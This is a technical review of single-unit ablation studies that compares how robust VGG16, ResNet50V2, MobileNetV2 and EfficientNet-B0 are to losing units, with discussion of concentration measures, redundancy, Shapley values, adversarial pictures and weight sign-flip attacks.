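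The *Lorenz curve*, which economists use for incomes, shows the whole distribution. To draw it, sort the units from least to most harmful, then plot the share of units counted so far against their share of the total damage. If every unit does equal damage, the curve is a straight diagonal. If one unit does all of it, the curve stays at zero until the last unit and then shoots up to one. The *Gini coefficient* is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. For $n$ scores sorted so that $s_1$ is the smallest,

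$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,s_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The table shows three layers of 64 units, all with a mean score of 0.02.

| Scores in the layer | Maximum | Top unit's share | Top four units' share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at 1.28, the rest at 0 | 1.28 | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Four units at 0.32, the rest at 0 | 0.32 | 25% | 100% | 0.94 |
| All units at 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 0 |

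These three layers would look identical in a graph of layer averages. In the top row, removing one particular unit typically changes the predicted class, while removing any of the other 63 has no effect. In the bottom row, removing any unit lowers the confidence by two hundredths. The Gini coefficient clearly separates the top and bottom layers, but it barely distinguishes a layer with one critical unit from one with four. The maximum and the top unit's share distinguish those better.

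The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects. Dividing every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged, so a network in which no removal matters can still have a Gini of 0.98. Negative scores can also push the Lorenz curve below zero and the coefficient above one. A simple solution is to set the scores of anti-critical units to zero and report the number of these units and their original total score separately.

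Averaging over pictures can also hide concentration. Suppose there are 64 pictures and 64 units, and each picture depends entirely on a different unit. For any one picture, a single unit accounts for all the damage, and the Gini coefficient is 0.98. After averaging, every unit has the same score and the coefficient is zero. Comparing the coefficients for single pictures with that for the averaged scores shows whether the same units are critical across pictures.

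### Comparing a layer of 16 with a layer of 512

Diviš and Hrúz plot one average score per layer. If one unit scores 1.6 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.1 in a layer of 16 units and about 0.003 in a layer of 512. The worst single failure is the same in both layers, but the narrower layer's bar in the graph is 32 times as tall. MobileNetV2's first projection layer has 16 units and VGG16's last layers have 512, so a difference between their averages can come partly from width.

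The average damage from removing each unit in a layer is the damage to expect if a random unit fails, but it doesn't show how bad the worst failure is. Diviš and Hrúz partly make up for this by colouring a layer red if removing at least one of its units lowered the confidence by 0.5 or more, or changed the class. This tests the maximum, but its bias is opposite to the average's, since a layer of 512 units has 32 times as many chances to turn red as a layer of 16.

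The other measures also depend on width. If removing each of a layer's $n$ units is equally harmful, the top unit's share is $1/n$. The highest possible Gini is $1 - 1/n$, or 0.94 for 16 units and 0.998 for 512. Multiplying the Gini by $n/(n-1)$ raises its maximum to 1 at any width.

Pooling all the units of a network avoids comparing layers, but the networks also differ in size, so the top 1% is 42 units in VGG16 and 171 in MobileNetV2. An absolute count, such as the smallest number of units that together account for half the total damage, is easier to compare. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, each pair of expansion and depthwise units should count as one unit. The statistics that Diviš and Hrúz published with their code may be enough to calculate these figures without new experiments.

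### When two units back each other up

Suppose two units detect the same striped texture and later layers need only one of them. Accuracy is 90% with both units, 90% with only one, and 40% with neither. Each unit therefore scores zero when removed alone. That score is correct if the aim is to find single points of failure, because removing either unit alone doesn't reduce accuracy. But deleting both because each scored zero would lower accuracy by 50 percentage points.

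A score of zero can also mean that nothing uses the unit, and removing units one at a time doesn't distinguish an unused unit from one with a backup. *Frivolous Units* (2019) separates *prunable* units, which a network can lose without much change, from *redundant* units, whose activity duplicates that of others. The paper shows how to widen a network so that it gains one kind without the other. For example, if the new units detect patterns that no existing unit detects, but no later layer takes input from them, they are prunable but not redundant.

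Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested pairs of units directly. They trained a small fully connected network to classify handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. They removed units by setting their incoming weights to zero, which silenced the units completely because the network had no biases or batch normalization.

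The effect of removing a single unit from the first hidden layer varied widely. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing any one of four others among the 20 had very little effect, with a drop of 1.4 points for one of them. Removing another unit lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, almost entirely through errors on the digit 1. Removing a different unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so even a very useful unit can be anti-critical for one class.

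Meyes and colleagues then removed pairs of units and found that some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. The excess was largest for units 4 and 16. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of the sixes correctly after losing either unit alone, but misclassified them after losing both. Improvements could also exceed the sum. Removing units 5 and 10 together improved the classification of fives by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for the single removals.

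This is direct evidence of backup, but it comes from one layer of a tiny network, with only 190 pairs of units to test. MobileNetV2 has about 145 million pairs, and testing them all on 150 pictures would take almost 22 billion forward passes.

Testing for backup in a large network requires choosing which units to remove together. Meyes and colleagues removed filters with similar weights from VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG16, in groups of 1% to 25% of a layer. Two of the later layers were much more sensitive than the rest. In another late layer, removing 25% of the filters reduced accuracy hardly more than removing 10%, which they take as a sign that other filters may hold the same information. Their VGG-19 had batch normalization, which turns a zeroed filter's output into a constant, and these constants may have caused some of the measured damage.

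Adding up single scores can also overestimate joint damage. Removing either an expansion unit or its depthwise filter may cause a ten-point drop, and removing both may cause the same drop. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this pattern in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in cells. Removing two learned features together had 0.74 times the effect of the single removals added up, and removing three had 0.59 times. Joint damage below the sum suggests that the units' contributions overlap. The paper calls this redundancy, a term also used for the digit network, where joint damage above the sum suggests that units stand in for each other.

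### Averaging over many damaged networks

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, developed a score that takes backups into account. They borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's reward fairly among its members. To compute it, put all the units in random order, remove them one by one, and record how much performance falls when each unit's turn comes. Then repeat with many other orders and average:

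$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Here $V$ is a performance measure such as accuracy, and $S$ is the set of units still working after unit $i$ is removed. In the striped texture example, removing the first of the two units has no effect on performance, and removing the second lowers it by 50 points. Each unit is removed first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 25. The two values add up to the 50 points lost when both units are removed, whereas the single-removal scores add up to zero.

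The Shapley value is the only way to divide up performance that meets three conditions. Units that never change performance get zero, units that are always interchangeable get equal values, and a unit's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each. Calculating it exactly requires testing the network with every subset of units, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated it by sampling. They stopped each removal sequence once the network was performing too badly for further removals to matter. They used most of the samples on units near the boundary of the top 100, where the ranking was still uncertain. Each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold.

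They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer, and removed each filter by replacing its output with its mean. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74% to 38% when they removed the ten filters with the highest values (less than 0.1% of the total), and to 8% when they removed the top 20. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. They measured accuracy on images they had not used to compute the values, so the effect of the top filters doesn't just reflect chance in the sample.

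Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by the damage from removing each one alone. For four example classes, removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value lowered accuracy on the class more effectively than removing those ranked highest by single-removal damage. This supports the claim that single removals miss important units, although each class had only 25 pictures for computing the values and 25 for testing.

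The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 pictures, but their figures of 3,000 removal orders, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, suggest closer to 4.5 million. Even 4.5 million passes would process about 576 million pictures, while removing each filter once and testing on the same 25,000 pictures would process 430 million.

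Training can change how concentrated the effects are, even when the architecture stays the same. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, to recognize gender in photographs of faces, once normally and once with dropout, which switches off random filters during training. With dropout, more filters had values close to zero, and removing the most valuable ones hurt performance less, though removing the top 30 still ruined it. Comparisons between architectures therefore need to account for how each was trained.

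### Features spread over many units

In some networks, removing almost any single unit has little effect, even when the information it carries is important. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found this in a language model with 125 million weights. Some of its units responded to recognizable features. One distinguished function words from content words, and removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001.

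Oskin then removed the feature itself. A feature can correspond to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of values across many channels, and subtracting that pattern from the layer's output removes the feature from all the units that carry it. This increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For a feature that marks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228. Oskin concludes that when units are redundant, researchers who remove units instead of directions systematically understate importance.

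A ratio doesn't show the absolute size of an effect. If removing a random direction has an effect of 0.0001, an effect 148 times as large is still only about 0.015. The model also had an unusual layer design and processed text. In an image classifier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed learned features at every position in the image. This lowered the correct class's score before softmax by only 0.098 on average and did not substantially change the final decision. Evidence can therefore be spread over several features as well as over several units.

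Measuring concentration is meaningless when single effects are smaller than numerical noise. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined a model with 250,880 neurons. The median effect of removing one was 0.000024, while a sham change no bigger than a rounding error had an effect of about 0.0001. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, the single effects always added up to a negative number, but removing the whole group did harm in 90% of cases. A Lorenz curve of those single effects would mostly show noise. Running the same sham test on image classifiers would give a minimum score below which rankings are meaningless.

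*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) goes further, claiming that redundancy makes single-unit removal uninformative and citing Meyes and colleagues among others. The results from Meyes and colleagues don't support such a broad claim, since removing just one unit caused a 44.5-point drop. A large effect shows that the network depends on the unit and has no adequate backup. A small effect is ambiguous because the unit could have backups or do very little. This ambiguity matters most for networks that seem robust because their scores are low.

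*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured this ambiguity in models that process both pictures and text. The study removed a group of attention heads (components that move information between positions), collected the examples whose answer changed, and checked whether removing any single head would have changed it too. In Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could change 85.5% of those answers. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The study concludes that redundancy depends on architecture, but a comparison of two models that also differ in training can't establish that.

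Once the single removals are complete, running the same test on the four image classifiers would take only one more forward pass per picture, with the 20 highest-scoring units removed together. Units that back each other up perfectly score zero when removed one at a time, so they would not be among those 20. The test should also include groups of similar filters, like those that Meyes and colleagues used in VGG-19.

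## The direct comparison of VGG16, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0

Only one known study removes single units from all four of these networks and compares the damage. Diviš and Hrúz presented it in 2021 at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference. They wanted to see how successive design improvements (residual connections, depthwise convolution and scaling) had affected the stability of a network's decisions. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, they found single units whose removal made the network misclassify many pictures. In VGG16 and ResNet50V2, removing even the most critical units had little effect on accuracy.

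### The networks and the pictures

Diviš and Hrúz used the pretrained Keras versions of the four networks without retraining them. They chose two ImageNet classes, "street sign" and "mountain bike", and collected 150 pictures of each. They kept only pictures whose correct class received a confidence above 0.8, so that the filters would respond strongly. They scored each removal by its criticality, with the threshold set at 0.

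The graphs in the paper cover only the mountain bike class. For the street sign class, Diviš and Hrúz report in one sentence that the early layers had significantly higher criticality. They consider street signs a fairly simple class and think this result supports the intuition that early layers handle simple features. They put more graphs and the stored statistics for both classes online with their code.

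The paper does not specify which part of ImageNet the pictures came from. ImageNet's validation set, the labelled pictures kept out of training, has only 50 per class, so at least 100 of the 150 mountain bikes must have come from somewhere else. If they came from the training set, the networks had already trained on them, and their confidence on these pictures may be unusually high.

### Average criticality by layer

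Diviš and Hrúz printed no table of the layer averages they plotted, so the following ranges come from the axes of their graphs.

- In VGG16, the averages stay within about 0.05 of zero.
- In ResNet50V2, they reach about 0.1, with the peak in the early layers.
- In MobileNetV2, they come close to 1 in some layers.
- In EfficientNet-B0, they are near or above 1 in some layers.

The highest averages in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are in the first projection layers. They are about ten times as high as the highest average in ResNet50V2 and twenty times as high as the highest in VGG16.

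An average near 1 is very high, because the score runs from 1 to 2 on misclassified pictures and stays below 1 on the rest. If the pictures that keep their class score close to zero, an average of 1 means that removing a random unit from the layer changes the prediction on between half and all of the pictures. Because no unit can score above 2, an average of 1 also requires at least a third of the units to score 0.5 or more, which is at least six units in a layer of 16. The effects are therefore concentrated in a few layers of the network, but many units in those layers are critical.

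The poster for the same study shows the units of one of these layers, the projection layer of MobileNetV2's second block. Diviš and Hrúz say the graph shows the 20 most critical units, but its labels cover all 24 units in the layer. The graph's scale runs from −0.25 to 1.75, so the highest score, or the error bar around it, comes close to the cap.

Layer averages favour wide layers, which matters when comparing MobileNetV2 with ResNet50V2. If ResNet50V2's peak average of 0.1 belongs to a layer of 256 units, the scores in that layer would add up to about 26. The MobileNetV2 layer, with 16 units and an average of 1, has a lower total of 16 but far more damage per unit. A safety engineer looking for single points of failure would therefore still worry more about MobileNetV2.

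The graph for VGG16 may also be incomplete. Its labels run from `block1_conv1` to `block5_conv2` and omit `block5_conv3`, the last of the thirteen convolutional layers. None of VGG16's 20 most critical units is in that layer, as one would expect if the analysis had skipped it. The missing layer has 512 units, an eighth of the network's total.

### Accuracy after removing the most critical units

Diviš and Hrúz then ranked each network's units by criticality and measured accuracy on the pictures after removing the highest-ranked units. Removing the top 20 had a major effect only in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. They extended the test to the top 100 units for MobileNetV2, where mean accuracy reached about 0.8 only near the 50th-ranked unit.

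The result depends on whether the researchers removed the units together or separately. They most likely removed one unit, measured accuracy, and restored the unit before removing the next. Their graphs for MobileNetV2 rise from left to right, which they attribute to the decreasing criticality of the units, and each position on the axis is labelled with a single unit. However, they write that they "gradually masked" the most critical units, which would normally mean switching off one unit, then two, then three, with accuracy falling along the way.

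On that reading, MobileNetV2 has roughly 50 units whose individual removal can make the network misclassify about a fifth of the pictures or more. An accuracy of 0.8 means that 30 of the 150 mountain bikes get the wrong label. These 50 units are only 0.3% of the network's 17,056, so a random failure of one unit would almost never affect any of them.

It also means that the high stability of VGG16 and ResNet50V2 applies only to single failures. The experiment probably did not test whether both networks keep working after losing 20 critical units at once, although the word "gradually", taken literally, implies that they do. Either network could still be vulnerable to losing several units that back each other up.

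Diviš and Hrúz expected accuracy to rise as they moved down the ranking. They regard such a rise as proof that their analysis is reliable, but it is weaker evidence because they used the same pictures to rank the units and to measure accuracy. All the pictures started with the correct class above 0.8, so the intact networks classified every one correctly. The accuracy lost after removing a unit is therefore the share of pictures that changed class, and those pictures also produce the highest criticality scores. For example, a unit with an average criticality of 1.5 must have changed the class on more than half of the pictures, so the low accuracy after its removal follows from the score and doesn't independently confirm it. Ranking the units on half of the pictures and measuring accuracy on the other half would have tested the ranking independently.

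The accuracy test measures the effect of individual units, so it can detect a damaging unit whose effect would be diluted in the average of a wide layer. If VGG16 had a unit as damaging as MobileNetV2's worst, that unit would have appeared at the top of the ranking and its removal would have lowered accuracy sharply, but no such unit appeared. The test is therefore better evidence than the layer averages that the two pairs of networks differ in their worst single failures, at least on these pictures.

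The difference is too large to be explained by which pictures happened to be chosen. With 150 pictures and an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, while the loss is 20 points. Chance matters more for the unit rankings in VGG16 and ResNet50V2, where the effects are small. Four misclassified pictures with a score of 2 each are enough to give a unit an average of 0.05, so a different set of mountain bike pictures could noticeably change the top 20.

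### Where the 20 most critical units are

The labels on the accuracy graphs identify all of the top 20 units in each network. The table shows how many of them are in each layer or group of layers, and the number after "of" is the total number of units there. The layer names are from Keras.

| Network | Location of the 20 most critical units |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | stage 1: 5 of 128; stage 2: 6 of 256; stage 3: 3 of 768; stage 4: 1 of 1,536; stage 5: 5 of 1,536 |
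| ResNet50V2 | `conv2_block1_0_conv`: 12 of 256; `conv2_block1_1_conv`: 3 of 64; `conv3_block4_1_conv`: 1 of 128; four layers in the last group of blocks: 4 of 3,584 |
| MobileNetV2 | projection layers of `expanded_conv`: 6 of 16; `block_1`: 2 of 24; `block_2`: 7 of 24; `block_3`: 3 of 32; `block_6`: 1 of 64; `block_13`: 1 of 160 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | projection layers of `block1a`: 6 of 16; `block2a`: 6 of 24; `block3a`: 7 of 40; `block4a`: 1 of 80 |

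In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, all of the top 20 units are in projection layers. These layers hold only about 9% of the units in each network, so a random choice of 20 units would include fewer than two from them on average. The top units are also close to the input. In MobileNetV2, the first four projection layers have 96 units in total, including 18 of the top 20. In EfficientNet-B0, the first projection layers of the first three stages have 80 units in total, including 19 of the top 20.

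In EfficientNet-B0, all 20 of these units belong to blocks without a shortcut. In MobileNetV2, 13 do, but the other seven are in `block_2`, which has a shortcut, and they include the two most critical units in the network. A shortcut around a block therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is robust to removing a unit in it.

Twelve of ResNet50V2's top 20 units, including the first seven, are in `conv2_block1_0_conv`, a layer on the shortcut of the first block. Three more are in the first ordinary convolution of the same block. In one caption, Diviš and Hrúz place all of the network's "few critical neurons" in the shortcut layer. The labels of the top 20 don't support this for the whole list, although the claim could hold for the top seven. An experimenter who left out the shortcut convolutions, for example by counting only the layers inside blocks, would miss most of the network's top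 20 units.

VGG16's critical units are spread unevenly over all five stages. The first two stages hold 9% of the network's units but 11 of its 20 most critical ones. The other three networks show a stronger concentration of critical units in early, narrow layers. The pattern in VGG16 is tentative because the effects used to rank its units are so small.

### The explanation by projection layers

Diviš and Hrúz attribute the difference to projection layers. They argue that these layers may help a network represent complex features, but also create very critical dense connections, especially near the input. They say ResNet50V2 is more stable because it has no projection layers.

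The locations of the top 20 units in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 fit this explanation well. ResNet50V2 fits it less neatly, because the paper uses "projection layer" in two ways. Under the graph of layer averages, Diviš and Hrúz write that ResNet50V2's criticality peaks in its early projection layers, but under a later graph they attribute the network's stability to having no projection layers. Both statements can be true if the early peak is in the shortcut convolutions, which also project one number of channels to another, and the missing layers are the narrow ones at the end of MobileNetV2's blocks. However, the shortcut convolution in ResNet50V2's first block widens its input fourfold, while MobileNetV2's projection layers compress theirs.

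Diviš and Hrúz found that the critical units and the projection layers coincide, but they did not change any network to see whether the effect would disappear, so the study doesn't show that the layers cause the criticality. They suggest further research on the balance between the position of the first projection layer, the number of critical units and accuracy.

Their removal method may also exaggerate the effect in these layers, because a zeroed projection filter can still pass on a large constant. All 40 of the top units in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are in such layers, whereas the 12 top units in ResNet50V2's shortcut convolution pass on only their biases when zeroed. The constants could therefore account for part of the gap between the two pairs of networks. Repeating the test on these 40 units with mean replacement would show how much of the gap they explain, and would take 6,000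 forward passes on the same mountain bike images.

### The test on adversarial pictures

An adversarial picture is one altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, to make a classifier choose the wrong class. Diviš and Hrúz suspected that the critical units made such attacks possible. If so, switching them off should help the network recover the correct class.

Diviš and Hrúz made the altered pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and then shifts every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. They did not aim for a particular wrong class. They repeated the step until the confidence, presumably in a wrong class, passed 0.5, or stopped after 20 steps. The attack worked better on some of the four networks than on others, so the networks started the test with different accuracies. They then removed the same critical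 units as before and measured accuracy on the altered pictures.

Contrary to the hypothesis, removing a critical unit generally did not improve accuracy. In VGG16, removing any single unit hardly changed accuracy. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, removing any one of a few critical units in projection layers did raise accuracy. The scale for MobileNetV2's 20 most critical units ends at about 0.3, while the scale for its top 100 extends to 0.8, so the units whose removal helped most seem to have ranked below the top 20. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most critical units let the attack through.

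Diviš and Hrúz suggest that the exceptions might help a car's software detect attacks. The software could switch off a chosen set of units on an occasional video frame, leave that frame out of the driving decision and check for irregular behaviour. They caution that anyone choosing the units would have to consider both the mean and the standard deviation of the accuracy.

However, the gains may have little to do with attacks. An altered picture can end up near the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance could return it to the correct class. Removing a unit from MobileNetV2's early projection layers disturbs the output strongly, so it would sometimes correct the class by chance, while removing one from VGG16 disturbs the output too little. That would also explain why Diviš and Hrúz found the effect only in projection layers. One could test this by adding random noise of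 the same strength to the layer and checking whether accuracy rises as often.

### Limits of the comparison

The comparison includes only one network from each family, so the results for VGG16 and MobileNetV2, as Keras distributes them, may not hold for other plain stacked or depthwise-separable networks. Diviš and Hrúz also wanted to study scaling, among other improvements, but EfficientNet-B0 is unscaled.

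The study also has only one trained copy of each network. Because training starts from random weights, a second copy of MobileNetV2 would have different filters in its first projection layer, and its worst unit might be more or less critical. Without several copies, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two networks is due to chance in training. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 were trained separately, but their critical units are in the same places, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The two networks have similar blocks and the same widths in their first layers, so the cause could be the block's design or something else they share.

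Results for one class out of 1,000 are weak evidence about a whole network, because a unit can matter for one class and hardly at all for others, as Meyes and colleagues saw in their digit network. Every class depends on basic features from the early layers, so early units that are critical for mountain bikes are probably critical for many other pictures too. The brief report on street signs is consistent with this. There is less reason to expect the same of late units, such as the one in MobileNetV2's `block_13` or the five in VGG16's last stage, which may respond to something specific to bicycles.

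Restricting the test to confidently classified pictures leaves out those most easily pushed into another class, so removing a unit may do more damage on an ordinary mix of pictures than these results suggest. The restriction also hides most of the benefit a removal could bring, because every picture was classified correctly at the start and there were no mistakes to correct.

The cutoff of 0.8 may also treat the networks unequally. A picture that starts at 0.81 and one that starts at 0.99 both qualify, but they differ in how much disturbance they can absorb. Before softmax, the gap between the scores of two classes is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a single rival holds all the remaining probability, the gap is

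$$\ln\frac{0.81}{0.19} \approx 1.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

The scores of a network whose confidence is typically 0.99 can therefore shift about three times as far before its answer changes. Diviš and Hrúz do not report each network's average starting confidence, or whether all four received the same pictures. If MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 started with lower confidences, some of their fragility would come from that smaller margin. This is easy to check with the published networks, since it takes one forward pass per picture and no removals.

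### The extension to object detectors

Diviš and colleagues extended the method to several object detectors in work presented at a workshop on AI safety engineering in September 2022. Removing a unit can make a detector misclassify an object or get its position wrong, and their metric covers both errors.

They computed statistics for each neuron on the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. This test was broader than the one on mountain bikes because COCO has 80 object classes and its validation pictures are separate from the training pictures. As in the first study, they then examined how stable the networks were without their most critical neurons.

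Removing one neuron could significantly change a detector's precision, but the abstract by Diviš and colleagues does not give the size of these changes or rank the detectors. The extension therefore supports the claim that critical single units exist outside image classification, but it does not measure the gap between VGG16 and MobileNetV2 again.

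## Whether other experiments find the same differences

Other researchers have damaged many of the same network designs by different methods, and they usually tested more than the one class that Diviš and Hrúz plotted. MobileNetV2 broke easily in most of the experiments that included it. VGG16 and the residual networks look robust under some kinds of damage and fragile under others.

### Removing groups of units

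Hayne and colleagues switched off units in groups, one group at a time. They sorted a layer's units into sixteen groups of equal size by how strongly each unit responded on average and how much more strongly it responded to a chosen class than to other classes. They scored each removal by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes, so a fall from first place to fourth scores 3.

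One study tested AlexNet on 50 classes, and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 on eight. In all four networks, removing the group of units with the strongest and most selective responses did the most damage. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing other groups could also push the correct class far down the ranking.

The MobileNetV2 result is compatible with the 2021 study, in which many units of the first projection layer were critical at once. The ResNet101 result is harder to reconcile, because the 2021 study found that ResNet50V2 behaved like VGG16, while here ResNet101 behaves like MobileNetV2. But Hayne and colleagues compared groups within each network and averaged over its layers, so their results show how the damage is distributed and don't rank the networks by total damage.

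Their explanation is that batch normalization spreads information about a class over more units. This fits all four networks, since their copy of VGG16 in fact had no batch normalization. Damage was concentrated in the two networks without it and more widespread in the two with it. But those last two also have shortcuts, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Group size also varied with layer width. A sixteenth of a layer is 32 units in VGG16's last layers but would be a single unit in MobileNetV2's first projection layer. The effect of removing a group also varied widely between classes. In AlexNet, removing one group from the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while no removal pushed "junco", a small bird, down by more than 60. This variation is a reason for caution about the 2021 ranking, which relies mainly on mountain bikes.

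Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, chose units by measuring their effect on a class's score before softmax. Working backward from the class's output, they cut the connections leaving one unit at a time in each layer and recorded how the score changed over many pictures. They kept the units whose removal lowered the score significantly at the 5% level. Then they masked a growing share of the top-ranked units in each layer and measured accuracy on the class, averaging over ten ImageNet classes.

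The four networks were ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. Accuracy fell drastically in all of them before the masked share reached 20%, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Ahmad and colleagues plotted these results but gave no table of values.

MobileNetV2 was therefore more fragile than ResNet50V2, as in the 2021 study. ResNet18 was also fragile, although it is a residual network without MobileNetV2's narrow projection layers. Ahmad and colleagues describe ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 as the smaller architectures, which suggests that size could explain the result as well as network family does. "Smaller" must mean fewer weights here, because MobileNetV2 still has three quarters as many units as ResNet50V2.

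*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) examines single units in ResNet50 and in two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and uses attention to pass information between them. The study combined unit removal with artificial stimuli, natural pictures and changes to the input to test whether an interpretation of a unit was complete, falsifiable and relevant. Interpretations of five colour-selective units across the three networks met all three criteria. This suggests that single units can have an identifiable role even in networks with shortcuts. The result doesn't show which network is more robust, since the units came from a class that researchers already expected to be interpretable.

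### Early layers in plain networks

The critical units in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 were mostly close to the input. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) found the same weakness near the input in AlexNet, which has neither shortcuts nor projection layers. They removed random filters from one layer at a time by zeroing their weights and biases. They counted a picture as correct if the right class was among the network's top five, and by this measure the intact network was correct on 79.1% of pictures.

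Removing 30% of the filters in the first layer reduced this performance by more than 70%, and removing half reduced it by more than 95%. Removing even a single filter from a largely intact first layer caused a large drop. In the other four convolutional layers, performance declined roughly in proportion to the share of filters removed.

Cheney and colleagues also compared removing whole filters with removing the same share of a layer's weights at random. Removing filters did more damage in almost every case. Removing half of the first layer's weights reduced performance from 79.1% to 26.9%, while removing half the weights in any one of the last three convolutional layers left it at 70.8% or higher. The researchers suggest that a filter may hold information found nowhere else, and that a filter missing some of its weights can still pass on part of that information.

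VGG16 was tested only by adding random noise to its weights. When the noise was as large as the normal spread of weights in the layer, adding it to any layer after `block3_conv1` reduced the network's performance by less than about 5%. Earlier layers were generally more sensitive, but adding noise to `block1_conv2` reduced performance by only 3.6% on average. Early layers are therefore often fragile in plain networks too, though not always.

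### Flipping the sign of single weights

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) tested 48 ImageNet classifiers, including several ResNets and versions of VGG16, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. The attacker it considers can change a few bits in the memory that stores a network's weights. In the usual 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, so flipping that bit turns a weight of 0.8 into −0.8.

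Flipping a sign is not the same as removing a unit. Consider a standard edge-detecting filter with these weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -2 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights add up to zero, so a patch of uniform brightness gives an output of zero. If the −2 becomes 2, they add up to 4, and the filter responds to every bright patch, even one without an edge. Removing the filter would instead set its channel to zero. A network might therefore cope well with losing a unit but badly with a wrong sign inside it.

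Even for one weight, flipping the sign is a bigger change than setting it to zero. In a fully trained network the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of changing a weight $\theta_i$ depends mainly on the curvature $H_{ii}$ of the loss. A flip changes the weight by $2\theta_i$ and zeroing changes it by $\theta_i$, so the estimated increases in loss are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}(2\theta_i)^2 = 2H_{ii}\theta_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\theta_i^2$$

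By this estimate the flip does four times as much damage. The formula also gives a reason to attack the largest weights. The simpler of the study's two methods does this in the first ten layers and needs no pictures. The other method runs one picture of random noise through the network and also uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on each weight.

Both methods flip at most one weight per filter, because a second flip can partly cancel the first. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. Adding a third flip in an already damaged filter reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while adding it in a new filter increased the loss to 94%.

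The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each network lost to the flips. MobileNetV2 lost 99.8% after two flips, falling from 71.9% accuracy to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-B0 lost 48.5%, falling from 77.7% to 40.0%.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | 1 flip, by size | 2 flips, by size | 10 flips, by size | 1 flip, with gradient | 2 flips, with gradient |
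|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 73.4 | 13.0 | 53.8 | 88.9 | 13.0 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 70.6 | 10.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 51.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 22.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7 | 23.0 | 48.5 | 95.8 | 17.6 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 28.4 | 3.3 | 17.0 |
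| ViT-B/16 | 84.5 | 97.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 17.2 | 84.9 |

After one flip chosen by size, ResNet-50 and VGG16 lose less than MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which matches the 2021 ranking. After two flips, the order no longer matches, because VGG16 has lost slightly more than EfficientNet-B0.

MobileNetV2's accuracy collapses under both methods, and other small networks with depthwise filters do almost as badly. Flipping the signs of two weights chosen by size removes 99.7% of MNASNet 1.0's accuracy, 99.6% of ShuffleNetV2 1.0's and 81.3% of MobileNetV3-Large's. This may be because a 3×3 depthwise filter has only nine weights, so one wrong sign can disrupt much of the filter.

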